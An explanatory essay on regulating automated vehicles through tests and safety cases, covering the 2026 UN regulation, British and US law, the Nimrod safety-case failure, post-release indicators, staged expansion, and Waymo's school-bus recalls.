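On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved by one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition, and each member decides whether to put the rules into its own law.

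The binding version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that this was expected to take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take at least 13. That is unlikely because the parties that voted in June were unanimous, so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027.

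The UN regulation on automated driving systems requires both tests and a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must test it in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and run an audited safety management system. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record a co-chair of the drafting group saying that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This leaves a lot to the judgement of each country's approval authority. Because approval in one country counts in the others, a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be the most lenient.

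Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the rules on what evidence companies must provide to later regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. Ministers have aimed to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information. Cruise's dealings with its regulator illustrate the kind of problem this offence addresses.

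US federal law requires neither. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards for brakes, lights and other equipment, none of which cover how an automated system drives. NHTSA can demand crash reports, investigate defects and press for recalls. The agency now plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends.

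A safety case could still enter US law through the 1998 treaty. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin a process for adopting a new global regulation in whole or in part, and a member that decides not to adopt it must explain why.

Under Morrison's approach, every company faces the same fixed test, and skilful writing cannot turn a failure into a pass. But a system that is certain to meet the standard may still be unsafe. A manufacturer that knows the test can tune its software to it, and the autopilot that merged safely in a tight gap but crashed with a clear road ahead would have passed a test that contained only the tight gap.

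Aviation authorities have so far issued guidance on machine learning but no binding rules. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European regulator, asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will work, show that their data cover those conditions, and measure how the component performs on data it was not trained on. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not AI that flies without them. In its roadmap of the same year, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with less risky uses.

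| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Tests | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | Approved in June, should take effect in January 2027 | Required | Required |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, full operation planned for 2027 | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| US federal road rules | No standard for automated driving, rulemaking under way | Planned | Not required |
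| Aviation guidance on machine learning | Not binding | Expected | Similar evidence expected, though not under that name |

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. This danger had been in the design for decades.

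The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had been the best opportunity to find the flaw beforehand. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. Haddon-Cave traced these failures largely to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this belief.

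A company usually writes a safety case because it wants permission to operate, so even careful staff look for evidence that the system is safe enough. Leveson has made the same criticism of safety cases in general, and prefers that analysts try to show how a system could be unsafe.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. If an official thinks the shuttle is as likely to be safe enough as not, and its engineers could write a convincing case for 95 per cent of safe shuttles and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, a convincing case raises the probability only from 50 to 54 per cent:

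0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

If half the shuttles submitted to a tough review are safe, and the review passes 90 per cent of the safe ones but only 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, a shuttle that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. These figures are invented, but they show that a safety case is informative only to the extent that an unsafe system would have failed to get one.

### Making the argument harder to win

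Independent review is the obvious remedy, but it needs safeguards, because QinetiQ was nominally independent too. The university should choose the reviewer itself, pay the same fee whatever the verdict, and give the reviewer access to raw test results. It could also test the review by inserting ten errors into the reviewer's copy, such as a braking result from the wrong tyres. A reviewer who finds only four has probably missed many of the genuine errors too.

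Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to search for counter-evidence. They think a strong case should be so well supported that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion, and that people should challenge it as they would in a debate. For the shuttle, one engineer might spend a week on the test track trying to disprove the claim about the lidar, using umbrellas, black coats and wet cardboard. If the engineer can't disprove it, that is stronger evidence for the claim than another week of routine tests.

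The engineers can also say how sure they are of each claim. Suppose the safety case needs 20 claims to be true, and they are 99 per cent sure of each. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent if the doubts add up, and is about 18 per cent if they are independent. To be at least 95 per cent sure of the whole safety case, however the doubts combine, the engineers would need to be 99.75 per cent sure of every claim.

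This is a good reason to prefer short arguments with backups, in which one false claim is not enough to cause harm. The percentages are still judgements, but the university can check them over time. If a team is wrong about one in ten of the claims it calls 99 per cent certain, the official should give less weight to its next case.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written by the people who operate the aircraft in language they can use. He also proposed the name "risk case", which would avoid putting the desired conclusion in the title.

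### Indicators after release

A safety case contains predictions that engineers can check once the system is in operation. They can attach an indicator to each important assumption and decide in advance what result would make them act.

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 3 m/s² | Braking measured at every stop | Any result below 3.3 | Lower the top speed |
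| People rarely step out within 11 metres | Lidar record of each case | More than one a month at any place | Set a lower speed limit there |
| The backup rarely has to act | Number of times it takes over | Ten in a month | Suspend the service and investigate |
| The supervisor responds within 3 seconds | Unannounced drills | Any slower response | Retrain staff or reduce the number of shuttles each person watches |

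Such indicators give warning much sooner than collisions do. If the backup normally takes control four times a month, 12 or more takeovers in a month would happen by chance only about once in 1,100 months. The engineers would know within weeks that something had changed, whereas it might take years for enough injuries to occur on a campus to reveal the same change.

Airlines already work in a similar way. They report incidents as well as accidents, investigators look for causes, and the regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. The gain depends on people reporting incidents honestly.

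### Expanding in stages, and what an update changes

The operator can also limit how many people rely on the case before experience has tested it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider engineers who are 95 per cent sure, from how they designed and checked a system, that it has no dangerous fault. After a period without failure, these engineers can put the chance of ten times as many hours without one at about 96 per cent, even on the least favourable assumptions.

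A thousand hours of trials would then support 10,000 hours of service, enough to run nearly three shuttles for a year. If that year passed without a dangerous failure, the 11,000 hours of experience would support another 110,000, enough to run 30 shuttles for a year. Koopman has criticised this approach when developers rely only on tests and growing experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when developers start with justified confidence. For the shuttle, this requirement limits the approach to simple parts such as the backup.

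An update interrupts the sequence. The structure of the safety case lets the engineers trace which evidence depended on the old software. If they retrain the perception network, the brake tests and the proof about the backup still apply, but the simulations of the whole shuttle and the record of how often the backup takes over do not. The engineers therefore have to repeat the simulations and return to a smaller service for a while. They also have to look for indirect effects. For example, a new network that brakes more often may wear out the brakes sooner, and the old tests would then overstate the brakes' performance.

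### Waymo and the school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus while it shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had retracted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* states that Waymo identified the event by monitoring its cars in service. It lists the affected software as the releases from 20 August until a new one on 5 November.

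NHTSA began investigating on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason, so the company's monitoring and outside observers had each found the problem. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo said it had already installed across the fleet by mid-November.

The violations continued. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the car's question about the bus. Another Waymo car passed a bus there on 25 March while children were boarding, Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

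On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

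In a safety case, the claim that the update has been installed is separate from the claim that the cars now wait for school buses, and Waymo's evidence for the first did little to support the second. The January incident concerns a different part of the argument, the assumption that the remote agent will answer correctly. A developer who treats the agent as a safeguard relies on that assumption, and a change to the driving software alone would not make it true.

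*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. Leaving out the summer holidays, that is nearly five months of school. If the cars were still receiving one citation a month on average, the chance of having none in that time would be below 1 per cent, so violations have probably become rarer. However, a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the figure comes from the company.

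Crash statistics would not have revealed any of this. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) reports a company figure of 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not affect that number. If someone has thought to define an indicator for the specific rule, that indicator does show the problem.

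Other recalls have followed the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down for deep water on faster roads but not stop. Claims Journal reported that Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. School buses, floods and roadworks are ordinary on American roads, and a list of hazards could easily have included them. Waymo may well have listed them all and overestimated how well its cars would cope.

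### Is the public the test population?

Critics object that companies are using the public to finish their testing. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but a child getting off a school bus has not chosen to take part in the test. The child may also gain little from the service, while the company gains fares and data.

Supporters reply that waiting does harm too. Kalra and Groves (2017), in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. New human drivers also learn on public roads. Bloomfield and Rushby add that staged release is ethical even though early users face a higher estimated risk, provided the risk is tolerable from the first day.

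If the evidence before release already shows that the risk is tolerable, later monitoring is a precaution like those airlines take. But if the developer needs the miles on public roads to find out whether the risk is tolerable, the critics are right that people on those roads are taking part in an experiment without having agreed to it. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars are 10 per cent safer on the day of release, which is hard to establish beforehand.

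Driverless cars probably fall between these cases, and the answer can differ from one hazard to another. Waymo has strong evidence about injury crashes in the cities where it operates. It had much weaker evidence about school buses in the winter of 2025, after its own monitoring had found the fault and before anyone could know whether the update had worked. A company in that position can shrink its operating domain until it has the evidence. The Austin school district asked Waymo to do this by keeping its cars off the road while buses picked up and dropped off children, but Waymo kept driving during those times.
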